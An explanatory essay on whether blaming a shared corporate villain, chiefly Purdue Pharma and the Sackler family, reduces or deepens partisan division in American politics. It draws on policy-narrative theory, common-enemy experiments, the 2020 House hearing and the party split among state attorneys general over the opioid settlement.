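# Corporate villains and partisan division: Purdue Pharma, alcohol, Big Tech and frontier AI companies

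## What a shared corporate villain is meant to do

In American politics, a shared villain is a company or industry that organised groups on both the right and the left blame for harm, though not necessarily the same harm. Campaigners have given this role to opioid makers, alcohol producers, tobacco and oil companies, large internet platforms and, most recently, the developers of the most capable AI models. The appeal is partly political, based on the argument that if both sides are angry at a corporation, they have less reason to fight each other over the issue.

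A House hearing on December 17, 2020 is about as favourable an example as one could find. The witnesses included two members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The company had pleaded guilty to federal crimes the month before. James Comer of Kentucky, the senior Republican on the committee, told them that its Republicans and Democrats did not agree on much but all found the family's actions "sickening". Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, doubted that any family in America was more evil. Comer ended by saying that nobody in Congress was more pro-business than he was, but he still called the Sacklers "bad actors". He hoped for more hearings "where both sides actually agree" (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *The Role of Purdue Pharma and the Sackler Family*, official transcript, 2021).

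The claim to test is that agreement about who did wrong keeps the issue from splitting along party lines. In 2020, Purdue had almost no defenders left in Congress. If an industry had more defenders, one of the parties might protect it, and the issue could then divide much as other issues do.

Two camps matter most for the claim. The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust large corporations and elite institutions, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. The progressive left consists of Democrats and allied independents, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who see concentrated corporate power as a main cause of social harm. Some donors already act on the overlap between the two. NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank* describes this giving and notes that Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had found common ground with Hawley,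 JD Vance and Matt Gaetz on reining in Big Tech.

### Villains, victims and heroes

Political scientists can describe accusations like Comer's using the Narrative Policy Framework, a method for studying the stories people tell about public policy. It breaks each story into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, define the main characters by their relation to a harm: victims suffer or may suffer it, villains are responsible for it, and heroes offer some prospect of ending it. The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting. The moral is usually a policy solution or a call to action. A villain frame is a story in which the narrator names one actor as the cause of the problem and says this actor profits from it.

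People fight over who gets which part. At the hearing Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia, read out a 2001 email by Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue. "Abusers aren't victims," he had written. "They are the victimizers." The drug and the deaths are the same in his story as in the committee's, but the villain has changed places with the victim, and the natural moral becomes more policing of drug users. (His son David testified that he had since apologised for the remark.)

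*The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) also describes how narrators who present themselves as losing try to draw more people into the conflict, for instance by portraying the costs as spread over everyone and the benefits as going to a few. A corporation that profits while the public bears the costs fits that pattern very well. The paper also discusses the "devil shift", the habit of exaggerating an opponent's malice and influence. In a party fight that opponent is normally the other party, but a shared villain gives both parties an opponent outside their own dispute.

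But two groups can agree on the villain and still disagree about the hero and the moral of the story. Fred Keller, a Pennsylvania Republican, credited President Trump's leadership for progress against the epidemic. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, described the federal government as complicit in Purdue's misconduct because its 2007 settlement with the company had sent nobody to jail. Jones and colleagues observe that many American policy issues collapse into a single left-right dimension once they are popularized. A villain frame is a way to popularize an issue, so a campaign that adopts one runs that risk from the start.

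### How blame is supposed to hold the parties together

A shared corporate villain is supposed to give a complicated problem a simple cause, to which each side can attach its own grievance. Backing a remedy should then no longer look like a concession to the other party, so politicians from both parties could vote for it.

Casting Purdue as the villain simplifies the opioid crisis, in which prescribing doctors, regulators, hospital payment rules and later heroin and fentanyl all had some part. Researchers who use the narrative framework borrow four types of causal story from the political scientist Deborah Stone: intentional, inadvertent, accidental and mechanical. A villain frame shifts the explanation toward the intentional type. Comer made this shift openly when he allowed that Purdue might not have foreseen the damage at first, but said that the company kept marketing the drug after learning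 of it.

Members of Congress raised quite different grievances at the hearing. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, linked Purdue's conduct to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law that his party opposed. The law had made a small part of hospitals' Medicare payments depend on patient satisfaction, and Palmer argued that Purdue pushed its drug harder once pain management counted toward those payments. Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, contrasted the Sacklers' freedom with the prison terms of people, most of them people of colour, who had sold small amounts of drugs. Each man could condemn Purdue without accepting the other's complaint. The complaints did not divide strictly by party, since Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican who had practised criminal defence, also compared the family with street sellers who are sent to prison.

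The fullest account of how grievance leads to remedy comes from work on what its proponents call transpartisan coalitions. Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016), in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, distinguish these from older bipartisan coalitions, which moderates built from the centre outward. Transpartisan allies come from the ideological edges and may justify the same policy in very different ways. Each side can present the policy as its own, so neither has to defend a compromise.

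Their most successful case is prison reform. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* describes how Right on Crime, an initiative of a conservative think tank in Texas, tied shorter sentences to low public spending and to opposition to public employee unions. Its organisers did not coordinate aggressively or publicly with reformers on the left. Well-known conservatives such as Newt Gingrich and Ed Meese vouched for the proposals, which made it politically safer for Republican politicians to support them. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a major funder, credits the wider effort with sentencing reforms in 31 states.

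This is encouraging for the claim, but less so than it first appears. Hurlburt and Polimedio drew on four case studies and about a dozen interviews with practitioners, and only one of the four cases, prison reform, produced broad policy change. The coalitions they studied were better at disrupting existing policies than at constructing new ones. They did best on issues that were not central to holding either party together, and regulating an industry with deep ties to one party is unlikely to be such an issue. The prison reformers also agreed on a remedy, though for different reasons, whereas people who share a corporate villain still have to negotiate one. Comer's phrase "bad actors" suits penalizing one firm and leaving the rest of the drug industry alone, while someone who blames concentrated corporate power will probably want rules for the whole industry. The hearing could not test whether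 the two sides would agree on a remedy, because the committee had no bill in front of it.

### How the same blame can divide them

The rival mechanism starts from the same accusation, but the accused industry seeks protection and finds it in one party. That party's leaders begin to defend the industry or attack its critics. Their statements serve as elite cues, from which supporters learn which position belongs to their side, and voters then divide along party lines.

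Firms plausibly look for help when they come under attack. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* follows firms over time, allows for fixed differences between them, and estimates that they increase campaign contributions by 27% in response to opposition from stakeholders, measured by how many stakeholders had contested the firm. A politician who sides with an unpopular industry risks losing votes and so has reason to ask for more in return. But the estimate does not show how firms divide the money between the parties. If they give to both, the rest of the chain need not follow.

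Most of the evidence on how a party comes to side with an industry is from environmental politics. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) uses the ratings that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress. In 1969–70 most members had mixed records, with Democrats somewhat greener on average. By 2015–16 most were near one extreme or the other, depending on their party. Energy and mining employment also became more concentrated in Republican constituencies. In 1971–72 these industries accounted for 0.40% of employment in Democratic members' constituencies and 0.27% in Republican members' constituencies; by 2015–16 the figures were 0.24% and 0.74%.

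Differences in the places members represent cannot explain most of the gap between the parties. Karol compared senators from opposite parties who represent the same state, and so answer to the same voters, and found the gap between them about as wide as in the Senate as a whole. Karol's later book, *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), argues that interest groups and parties change each other, which makes it hard to say whether an industry chose its party or the party claimed the industry. As party leaders gained control of the policy agenda, they also pushed interest groups of all kinds to pick a side, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

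Protectors can also target people who crossed partisan lines. Evangelical organisers who worked on climate told Hurlburt and Polimedio that energy interests pressed evangelical leaders to rein in their environmentalist colleagues before a vote on a cap-and-trade bill to limit carbon emissions. The wider environmental movement was completely unprepared for this pressure.

Elite cues matter because few voters study policy closely. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these cues as shortcuts that people may follow with little regard for accuracy. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, shifted along with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They interpret this as a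 backlash, and ran a survey experiment to support that causal interpretation. If they are right, the rival mechanism could begin before the industry has spent anything, because a prominent Democrat who takes up the accusation may drive Republicans away from it.

Not every belief depends on cues from political elites. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives' doubts about global warming depended heavily on what they heard from political elites, but their doubts about evolution did not. Prominent issues also do not always divide one party from the other. Karol points out that reformers sometimes win over both parties, and some issues, including Prohibition, divide each party internally for as long as they last.

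### Three things that can polarize

"Polarization" covers several things that need not rise or fall together. Issue polarization is the gap between Republicans and Democrats in what they want done about one issue. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people in the other party, whatever the issue. Industry alignment is how far an industry's donations, lobbying and political defenders are concentrated in one party, so it concerns organisations more than voters.

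Suppose a company sells a sweetener that many people blame for illness. When a campaign against it begins, 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want the sweetener banned. Two years later, 72% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans do, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 8 and issue polarization has fallen. Over the same period, partisans' average rating of the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), drops from 35 to 25, so affective polarization has risen. Industry alignment has also risen, because the company used to split its donations evenly between the parties and now gives 85% of them to Republicans. A campaigner could truthfully report that the issue had depolarized, while an opponent could point to the donations and predict that Republican support for a ban would soon fall.

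A narrowing gap does not guarantee support for a remedy either. If Republican support had stayed at 40% and Democratic support had fallen to the same level, the gap would have closed, but the ban would have had less support than before.

In polls cited by Hurlburt and Polimedio, the partisan gap widened even on easing drug sentencing laws, the issue on which the transpartisan approach did best. Between 2001 and 2014, support rose from 41% to 48% among Republicans and from 48% to 66% among Democrats, so the gap grew from 7 points to 18. States were passing reforms during those years, which suggests that politicians can act together on an issue even as the gap between their voters grows. Americans have also become colder toward the opposing party. In the late 1970s nearly half of those who identified with a party felt relatively warm toward the other one, but by the time of the Stanford Social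 Innovation Review article fewer than 20% did. One successful coalition, or one hated company, is unlikely to do much to reverse a decline of that size.

### Four questions for any case

Because the two mechanisms begin with the same accusation, the accusation alone cannot tell them apart. What happens afterwards can, and four questions bring it out:

1. **What did each side accuse the company of?** Different grievances are no objection to the claim, since it allows for them. They do give the company an opening to satisfy one side and leave the other unsatisfied.
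2. **Did they want the same remedy?** A lawsuit, a tax, a warning label and a ban all punish a villain, but they appeal to different people. If the two sides wanted different things, the claimed mechanism stalled before any vote.
3. **Did votes and opinion stay cross-party?** Lawmakers and the public need separate answers, as drug sentencing shows, and so do the early and late years of a campaign.
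4. **Where did the industry's money and defenders go?** Donations to both parties count against the rival mechanism, though not decisively, because an industry can pay both and still have its loudest defenders in one.

The rival mechanism explains the split well if the industry's money and defenders were concentrated in one party before voters divided. If voters divided first, the industry may only have followed them.

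## What experiments show about common enemies

Hearings and elections can show that both parties blamed the same company, but it is hard to tell from them what effect the blame had, because a company that both parties condemn may have had few supporters to begin with. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly selecting who hears about an enemy.

The best-known early experiment on reconciling rival groups took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete in a tournament, which soon led to name-calling, raids and fights. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did little to reduce the hostility. It fell after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply, which gave the boys a shared goal rather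 than a shared enemy.

In the common ingroup identity model, which Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues set out in 1993, hostility between rival groups can fall when their members begin to see themselves as part of one larger group. A common enemy could bring this about by making the rivals' differences look small compared with their differences from the enemy. Some scholars have argued that the Soviet Union had this effect on American parties during the Cold War. With a corporate villain, the larger group might be patients, parents or ordinary people.

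The model depends on both sides having a similar idea of the larger group and of who belongs to it. When the political scientist Samara Klar encouraged Democratic and Republican women to identify with each other as women, their bias against the other party grew.

### A foreign enemy

*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test on American partisans. The researchers recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020 and gave each one of three Reuters articles at random. One described Russia, Iran and China conspiring against American military and political interests, a patriotic one covered Fourth of July celebrations, and a neutral one covered early human drawings found in South Africa.

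Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education, with extra pay for accuracy. Next, they saw another estimate, which they believed came from a supporter of the opposing party. It actually came from a bot that always gave a figure about 50 percentage points away from the participant's own. Participants could then revise their answer, and the researchers measured how far they moved toward the bot's estimate.

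The enemy article had no significant effect on Democrats. Republicans who read it moved less toward the supposed Democrat than those who read the neutral article, which is the opposite of what the common-enemy theory predicts. That comparison included only 314 people.

Jahani and colleagues report that the effect was strongest among Republicans with very strong conservative views, but their evidence for this is less clear. They compared the tenth of Republicans who most favoured their own side with the rest, combining readers of all three articles. The strongest partisans learned less from Democrats, but they might have done so even without a common enemy.

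On January 3, 2020, during the fieldwork, American forces killed Qassim Suleimani, an influential Iranian general, and many people feared war. Iran was one of the enemies in the article, so the researchers could compare Republicans who took part before the killing with those who took part afterwards. The later group moved even less toward the Democrat's estimate, whichever article they had read.

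The researchers could not control the timing, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which feature of the crisis made the difference. The crisis was also partisan, since a Republican president had ordered the strike and prominent Republicans accused Democrats of lamenting the general's death. The killing may have reminded Republicans of their quarrel with Democrats as much as the one with Iran.

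The researchers' own explanation involves a similar ambiguity. They argue that when two parties distrust each other enough, a common enemy raises the question of which side the other party is on. Their exit survey gives this some support. Republicans who had read the enemy article identified more strongly as American than those who had read the neutral one, but they did not identify more strongly with Democrats. Democrats who had read the enemy article identified less strongly as American. The patriotic article produced no backlash, so the enemy seems to cause the backlash more than the appeal to the nation does.

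A company could arouse the same suspicion, perhaps more easily than Iran could. It has employees, customers and lobbyists inside the country, and it may have given money to politicians. Each party can accuse the other of protecting it, sometimes with good evidence.

Still, the experiment measured how participants revised a guess about immigrants, which is narrower than issue or affective polarization. Immigration already divides the parties and has little to do with Iranian or Russian hostility. Republicans might become less willing to learn from Democrats about immigration and still agree with them about sanctions on Iran.

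### Blaming the superrich and the news media

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, with the same measures and population, so that researchers can compare them directly. The organisers received 252 proposals from academics and practitioners and chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. They randomly assigned 32,059 Republicans and Democrats to a treatment or a control group.

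The study measured partisan animosity, a form of affective polarization, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines how coldly people rated the other party with how much of 50 cents they kept rather than shared with one of its supporters. The control group averaged 68.1. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, by up to 10.5 points, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. For comparison, Americans' animosity toward the other party rose by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016.

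Two of the treatments named a culprit. A video on common economic interests presented the superrich as an enemy of most Democrats and Republicans, and a text about an "exhausted majority" blamed the news media for creating division to maximize their audience. An earlier working paper, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), gives figures for every treatment, including some that the published article's main text omits.

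| Treatment | What participants saw | Change in partisan animosity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive contact | British people bonding despite political disagreements | −10.47 |
| Exhausted majority | News media blamed for division; most partisans described as tired of it | −10.22 |
| Common national identity | Democrats and Republicans described as sharing an American identity that supports democracy | −9.20 |
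| Common economic interests | The superrich presented as a common enemy | −1.19 |
| Second control group | None of the 25 treatments | −1.77 |

The video about the superrich comes closest to the populist account of an elite that both sides should resent, and it had almost no effect. It outperformed only one other treatment, and the second control group showed a larger drop than the group that watched the video. When the money task is excluded, the video's effect on feelings toward the other party was too small to distinguish from zero.

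Voelkel and colleagues found little evidence that effects differed by party, though their study was not designed to detect such differences precisely. There is therefore little support for the idea that Republicans heard a Democratic argument about inequality and rejected it. Perhaps learning that the other party's voters have the same economic interests is not much of a reason to like them.

The exhausted-majority text is more encouraging for the idea of a shared villain, since it casts an industry as the villain. It reduced animosity and also lowered opposition to cooperation between the parties by about 2.5 points on another 100-point scale. But the text also described most partisans as belonging to one majority, presented data on how heavy news consumers misjudge the other side, and asked participants to advise others on taking back control from the media. The experiment cannot separate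 the effect of blaming the industry from the effects of these other elements.

The accusation was also unusual because the harm was partisan hostility itself. If the media created that hostility, the other party is less to blame for it, and readers have a reason to think better of its supporters. Blaming Purdue for overdoses gives them no such reason. However, the text also slightly increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept election results.

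National identity worked nearly as well without any villain. This result and the harmless patriotic article in the Iran experiment suggest that a sense of belonging may reduce hostility more than a common enemy does.

Even the better treatments weakened over time. When the researchers surveyed 8,644 participants about two weeks later, six of the ten treatments they retested still reduced animosity significantly, but the estimated effects on animosity were about 32% of their original size. Unlike a one-off experiment, a real campaign could repeat its message, though the industry it criticized would also respond.

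How party leaders treat each other may affect partisan hostility more than whether they agree. Huddy and Yair (2020), in *Reducing Affective Polarization*, ran two experiments with 937 partisans, who read a mock news story about a meeting between the Senate leaders Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. The story varied whether the two men were warm or hostile, and separately whether they compromised on immigration. Warmth reduced affective polarization, but compromise did not. However, an experiment by the political scientist Skytte, which Huddy and Yair discuss, found that both civility and agreement helped. If warmth matters more, a hearing like the one on Purdue could improve relations because voters see politicians from the two parties getting along, with the company only providing the occasion.

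### Choosing an enemy

The most pessimistic headline comes from a Frankfurt School press release, *Us versus them* (2026), which announced that simply mentioning an "enemy" group increases political disagreement by 8 to 35 percent. The underlying paper, *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026), describes a more elaborate procedure in which respondents chose the enemy themselves.

The researchers surveyed 12,960 Americans in three waves between March 2023 and October 2024. Everyone answered ten questions about facts or policies, five on economic subjects such as inequality and redistribution and five on cultural subjects such as immigration and abortion. A control group answered these questions first. Before answering them, other respondents chose from a list the group that they and people like them found most threatening, described their own side and the enemy, and said on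 which of the ten questions they expected the two to disagree. The researchers gave them no news or arguments.

The economic list consisted of billionaires who evade taxes, big business, Wall Street lobbyists, communists, trade union activists and people who could work but prefer to claim welfare. In the main analysis, anyone who chose one of the first three counted as an economic progressive, and everyone else as an economic conservative. A similar list of cultural enemies included evangelicals, supporters of the National Rifle Association and supporters of Black Lives Matter.

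Choosing an economic enemy first widened the gap between economic progressives and conservatives by 20%, averaged over all ten questions. Choosing a cultural enemy widened the gap between cultural camps by 10%. The range of 8 to 35% comes from analysing factual and policy questions separately within each subject area. Thinking about an economic enemy also affected answers to cultural questions, including factual ones such as how often immigrants commit crimes. The results held after the researchers controlled for party and were similar among independents, so party loyalty alone does not explain them.

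The experiment shows that campaigners who talk about corporate greed risk reminding some listeners of an older argument about capitalism and government, in which those listeners side with the company. It does not show that a common enemy divides people, because respondents had different enemies. One side felt threatened by big business and the other by trade unions.

The paper also contains some encouraging findings. About a third of respondents were progressive in their choice of economic enemy and conservative in their choice of cultural enemy, or the reverse. This mixed group includes people who distrust big business but feel threatened by cultural progressives, roughly the voters a left-right campaign against a company would try to recruit. The gap between cultural camps was about 6% smaller when respondents had thought about an economic enemy instead of a cultural one, and the mixed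 group accounted for the change.

However, compared with thinking about no political enemy, thinking about an economic enemy left the cultural gap unchanged and widened the economic one. A campaign against a company may therefore reduce partisan division if it takes the place of a fight about abortion, but increase it if there would otherwise have been no fight.

Respondents who expected the two sides to disagree on fewer than three of the ten questions became less divided than comparable people in the control group. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that an external threat might similarly draw attention away from domestic conflicts, although the Iran experiment gives little reason to expect this. A company that neither side associates with the other party may be more likely than a foreign state to reduce partisan division. Few companies have fitted that description as well as Purdue did in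 2020.

### Companies as enemies

These experiments do not settle the claim about shared corporate villains, because the enemies in them were mostly foreign states or social groups. The text about the news media blamed an industry but no particular company. Participants could choose "big business" from a list, but the main estimates combine those who did with those who chose billionaires or lobbyists.

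A proper test would tell a randomly chosen group that a particular company caused a harm and profited from it, and tell another group about the same harm without naming a culprit. It would then compare the two groups on how far Republicans and Democrats disagree about a specific remedy and how they feel about each other. Leaving aside experiments on political messages about AI, there appears to be no published study of this kind.

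Experiments on anti-corporate messages show that resentment of large companies can change people's opinions on policy. Prompting people to think about corporate responsibility lowers their support for bailouts, and telling them that trade benefits large companies makes them more negative about trade. But people who dislike large corporations may also turn against climate rules when they hear that large firms can cope with the rules more easily than small ones. Two groups could therefore resent the same company but disagree about whether to regulate it.

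Partisan differences also remain when a message has broad appeal. In American survey experiments in 2020, arguments about fairness won support for antitrust policy, which limits monopoly power, but arguments about prices did not. Republicans worried more than Democrats that antitrust would harm companies, and Democrats cared more about limiting corporate influence in politics.

The best experimental evidence for the rival mechanism concerns shopping. Panagopoulos, Green and colleagues (2020) gave Democrats and Republicans factual information about the political donations of retail and other chains. People became more willing to buy from chains that supported their own party and less willing to buy from those that supported the other. The effect appeared in national samples, and also when people received the information by direct mail instead of in a survey. Choosing a shop is very different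 from choosing a law, but the result suggests that campaigners who publicise a company's donations to one party may strengthen the case against it among the other party's voters while giving the first party's voters a reason to defend it.

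## Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family

Purdue Pharma was a privately held drug company in Stamford, Connecticut, and the Sackler family had owned it since 1952. In 1996 it began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. Within a few years the drug made up around 90% of its sales.

Purdue told doctors that slow release made OxyContin less addictive than other painkillers. Its executives also took advantage of many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, when it is stronger. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, read some of their emails about this to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform in December 2020. In 1997 a senior executive, Michael Friedman, told Richard Sackler about the doctors' belief. Friedman did not plan to correct it, and Sackler agreed. Another executive noted that because of this belief doctors were using OxyContin much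 earlier for pain unrelated to cancer.

In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and paid more than $600 million. Friedman and two other executives also pleaded guilty. Sales of the drug still rose from about $1 billion in 2007 to more than $3 billion in 2010, according to figures Kelly Armstrong gave the committee. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, described a doctor nicknamed "candy man", whom Purdue put on a no-call list in 2010 after complaints about her prescribing. Sales staff resumed contact the next year, and called her about 290 times in all between 2010 and 2018.

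Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies in November 2020. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reports that the company admitted falsely assuring the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its pills off the black market. It also admitted paying doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its drugs, and paying a medical records company to send doctors information that encouraged opioid prescriptions. Prosecutors charged the company but none of its owners or employees. From 2008 to 2018 the Sacklers received about $10.7 billion from Purdue, though they said nearly half went to taxes.

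Purdue was one of many companies involved. David Sackler told the committee that OxyContin was a tiny fraction of American opioid prescriptions. Governments also sued other drugmakers, wholesalers and pharmacies. Settlements across the industry total more than $50 billion, including $7.4 billion from Purdue, or less than 15%. Settlements reflect what a defendant can pay as well as what it did, so that percentage is only a rough guide to Purdue's share of the blame.

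### From the company to its owners

For years the public knew the Sacklers mainly as donors to museums and universities. In October 2017 *Esquire* and *The New Yorker* both published long articles that traced the family's fortune to OxyContin. Patrick Radden Keefe wrote the *New Yorker* article and later a book. In *Prepared Testimony of Patrick Radden Keefe* (2021), he told Congress that the family was extremely secretive and that one branch had been threatening to sue him.

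Campaigners then targeted the Sackler name. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had recovered from an addiction to OxyContin, founded the group P.A.I.N. and led protests inside museums that had accepted Sackler money. In 2018 bereaved families left pill bottles outside Purdue's headquarters. WHYY's *Partisan divide grows over opioid settlement plan* reports that parents who had lost children protested at Harvard's Arthur M. Sackler Museum in April 2019. The surname alone was enough to draw that protest, since Arthur Sackler had died in 1987, nine years before OxyContin went on sale.

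Maura Healey, the Democratic attorney general of Massachusetts, filed the first state lawsuit against individual members of the Sackler family, according to The Hill's *Sackler family points fingers at Purdue Pharma during House hearing on opioids*.

Blaming the Sackler family rather than Purdue probably helped the criticism spread to the right, because pro-business politicians such as Comer could condemn the family without condemning the rest of the drug industry. The Sacklers were offering part of their own fortune in return for protection from lawsuits, so blaming them also raised the question of how much they should pay. Purdue's guilty pleas had not settled this, and most of the later disputes were about it.

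### The hearing in December 2020

Members of both parties treated the Sacklers with open contempt. Carol Miller, a West Virginia Republican, asked whether they had ever gone to Appalachia to see the damage, and David Sackler replied that he had been there on holiday with his wife. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, said that injured officers avoided OxyContin because of its reputation on the street, and asked how people on the street could have learned of the danger before Purdue's board did. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, compared the family with El Chapo, the Mexican drug trafficker from whom the government was seeking $12 billion.

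Republicans and Democrats made similar arguments against the Sacklers. Members of both parties complained about unequal punishment, and Comer said that most prisoners in Kentucky were there for drug crimes and had forfeited their assets, while the Sacklers remained one of the richest families in the country. Comer, a former director of a community bank, also asked whether the family was using bankruptcy to shield its billions. Katie Porter, a California Democrat who had written a bankruptcy textbook, made a more technical version of the same point, asking why the law on fraudulent transfers should not reach the money the family had taken out of Purdue.

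Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, welcomed the outrage from both sides but wished that politicians had felt the same way during the crack cocaine epidemic, which devastated Black families. The parties may have agreed partly because of who the victims were. Opioids had killed people in rural Republican districts as well as in Democratic cities, and Republican members spoke of constituents they knew.

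The parties did quarrel about the date of the hearing. Purdue was negotiating a settlement worth billions, and Comer had asked the chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, to wait until January. He said he had spoken to the mediator and that nobody involved thought the hearing was a good idea then. He feared the publicity would delay a deal and leave victims with less, and he suggested that Maloney had given in to an opinion article in the *New York Times*.

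The committee's Republicans published their own account of the hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Opioid Epidemic Hearing Wrap Up* (2020). In its opening paragraph, they attack Purdue's marketing and then criticise Democrats for holding the hearing during the negotiations. The release quotes Comer's anger at length but leaves out his remarks about the two parties agreeing. Anyone who read only the release would have seen Republicans criticising both the Sacklers and Democrats, and missed the unity against the Sacklers that viewers of the hearing saw. As an elite cue, the release still presented the Sacklers as villains but gave Republican supporters no reason to think better of Democrats.

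### A settlement that split the states

The dispute over timing repeated a larger one from the year before. In September 2019 Purdue proposed to settle the lawsuits against it by declaring bankruptcy and becoming a public trust, whose profits would go to the states and other claimants. The Sacklers would give up the company and pay about $3 billion from their own fortune. Purdue's side valued the whole deal at up to $12 billion, but critics doubted that figure.

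The decision fell to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, most of whom run for office with a party label. Associated Press (2019) listed where each of them stood on October 11. Adding the party labels from American City & County's *State attorneys general across U.S. split on settlement with OxyContin maker* gives the following totals for the 48 states that had not already settled:

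| Party of attorney general | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 21 | 2 |
| Democratic | 3 | 22 |

The District of Columbia's Democratic attorney general also rejected the deal. The three Democrats who accepted it were from Michigan, Mississippi and New Mexico, and the two Republicans who refused were from Idaho and New Hampshire. The table counts North Dakota's attorney general as a Republican, which he was, although the magazine labels him a Democrat.

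So 43 of the 48 followed the party pattern, 14 months before the hearing at which Comer said everyone agreed. Both sides blamed Purdue, and nearly every state had sued it. The Republicans who accepted the plan generally argued that money now was better than years of uncertain litigation. Dave Yost of Ohio said the plan would "put money on the street" for treatment. Democrats replied that the sum was too small and that the plan let the family off too lightly.

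One explanation is that Purdue had allies in the Republican Party. According to the Associated Press's *States Split by Party on Accepting Purdue Pharma Settlement*, the company gave more than $680,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association between 2014 and 2018 and about $210,000 to its Democratic counterpart. Luther Strange, a former Republican attorney general of Alabama who had led the Republican association until 2017, was working for members of the Sackler family. A source told NPR that he used an association gathering in the summer of 2019 to persuade attorneys general to accept the plan. In public, meanwhile, he was criticising opioid lawsuits as a dangerous legal precedent without defending Purdue's conduct.

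Republicans who sued drug companies could also face opposition from their own side. Mike Hunter, the attorney general of Oklahoma, won $270 million from Purdue and beat Johnson & Johnson in court. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board accused him of scapegoating drug companies, and he narrowly won a primary in which a conservative challenger attacked him for hiring outside lawyers to bring the cases.

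This looks much like the rival mechanism, since the donations came before the split and a paid advocate had access to the officials who would decide. But other explanations also fit. Some states needed cash quickly, and others had laws that made it hard to pursue the Sacklers personally. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who studies attorneys general, told the Associated Press that Democrats had suffered a backlash over earlier settlements with mortgage lenders and saw a political risk in asking for too little. Tom Miller, Iowa's Democratic attorney general, rejected the deal but called it a close decision with good arguments on both sides.

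Josh Stein, the North Carolina Democrat who helped lead the negotiations, said that almost every state would have agreed if the Sacklers had guaranteed the payment, and that they refused. If he was right, the two parties disagreed little on principle and differed mainly over how much risk to accept from a family they both distrusted. A better offer could have resolved that disagreement.

### What Congress would and would not pass

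Congress agreed almost unanimously about opioids when it did not have to decide what to do about the Sacklers. In 2018 the House passed the final version of the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act by 393 votes to 8, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1. The law expanded addiction treatment, encouraged research on less addictive painkillers, and tightened checks on foreign packages that might contain fentanyl. Members could vote for it without taking a position on who had caused the epidemic, so the votes are weak evidence that having a villain made the opioid crisis a cross-party issue, though they are good evidence that it was one.

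A bill aimed at the family, the SACKLER Act, did worse. Maloney and Mark DeSaulnier, both Democrats, introduced it in March 2021. Purdue had filed for bankruptcy, and the Sacklers wanted the bankruptcy court to protect them from lawsuits even though they had not filed. The bill would have barred courts from cancelling claims by governments and tribes against people who had not filed for bankruptcy. The practice it targeted was close to the abuse Comer had described three months earlier.

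The bill gathered more than 55 cosponsors. Lawrence Wasden, the Republican attorney general of Idaho who had rejected the 2019 deal, testified for the bill at a hearing in June 2021. He said accountability for the epidemic was "not a partisan issue". *Bipartisan Attorneys General, Career Prosecutor, and Advocates Urge Congress* (2021), a release by the House Oversight Committee's Democrats, put his support in its headline. But it also quoted Alexis Pleus, whose son had died of an overdose, rebuking committee members for talking about the southern border instead.

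Times Leader's *Democrats push bill aimed at family that owns Purdue Pharma* (2021) called the SACKLER Act a long shot, and Congress never passed it. Opposing the bill did not require sympathy for the Sacklers, since bankruptcy courts had used the kind of liability releases it targeted to settle other mass lawsuits. Still, the bill was the clearest test of whether the two parties, which both condemned the Sacklers, would also agree on a law against them, and they did not.

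### The Supreme Court and the final settlement

The family's offer rose while Congress did nothing. In July 2021, Massachusetts, New York and 13 other holdout states accepted a settlement in which the Sacklers would pay about $4.5 billion. A federal judge threw out that deal in December (Mann, 2021, *Judge rejects Purdue Pharma's opioid settlement that would protect Sackler family*). The remaining states then secured an offer of up to $6 billion, but President Biden's Justice Department continued to challenge the family's legal protection.

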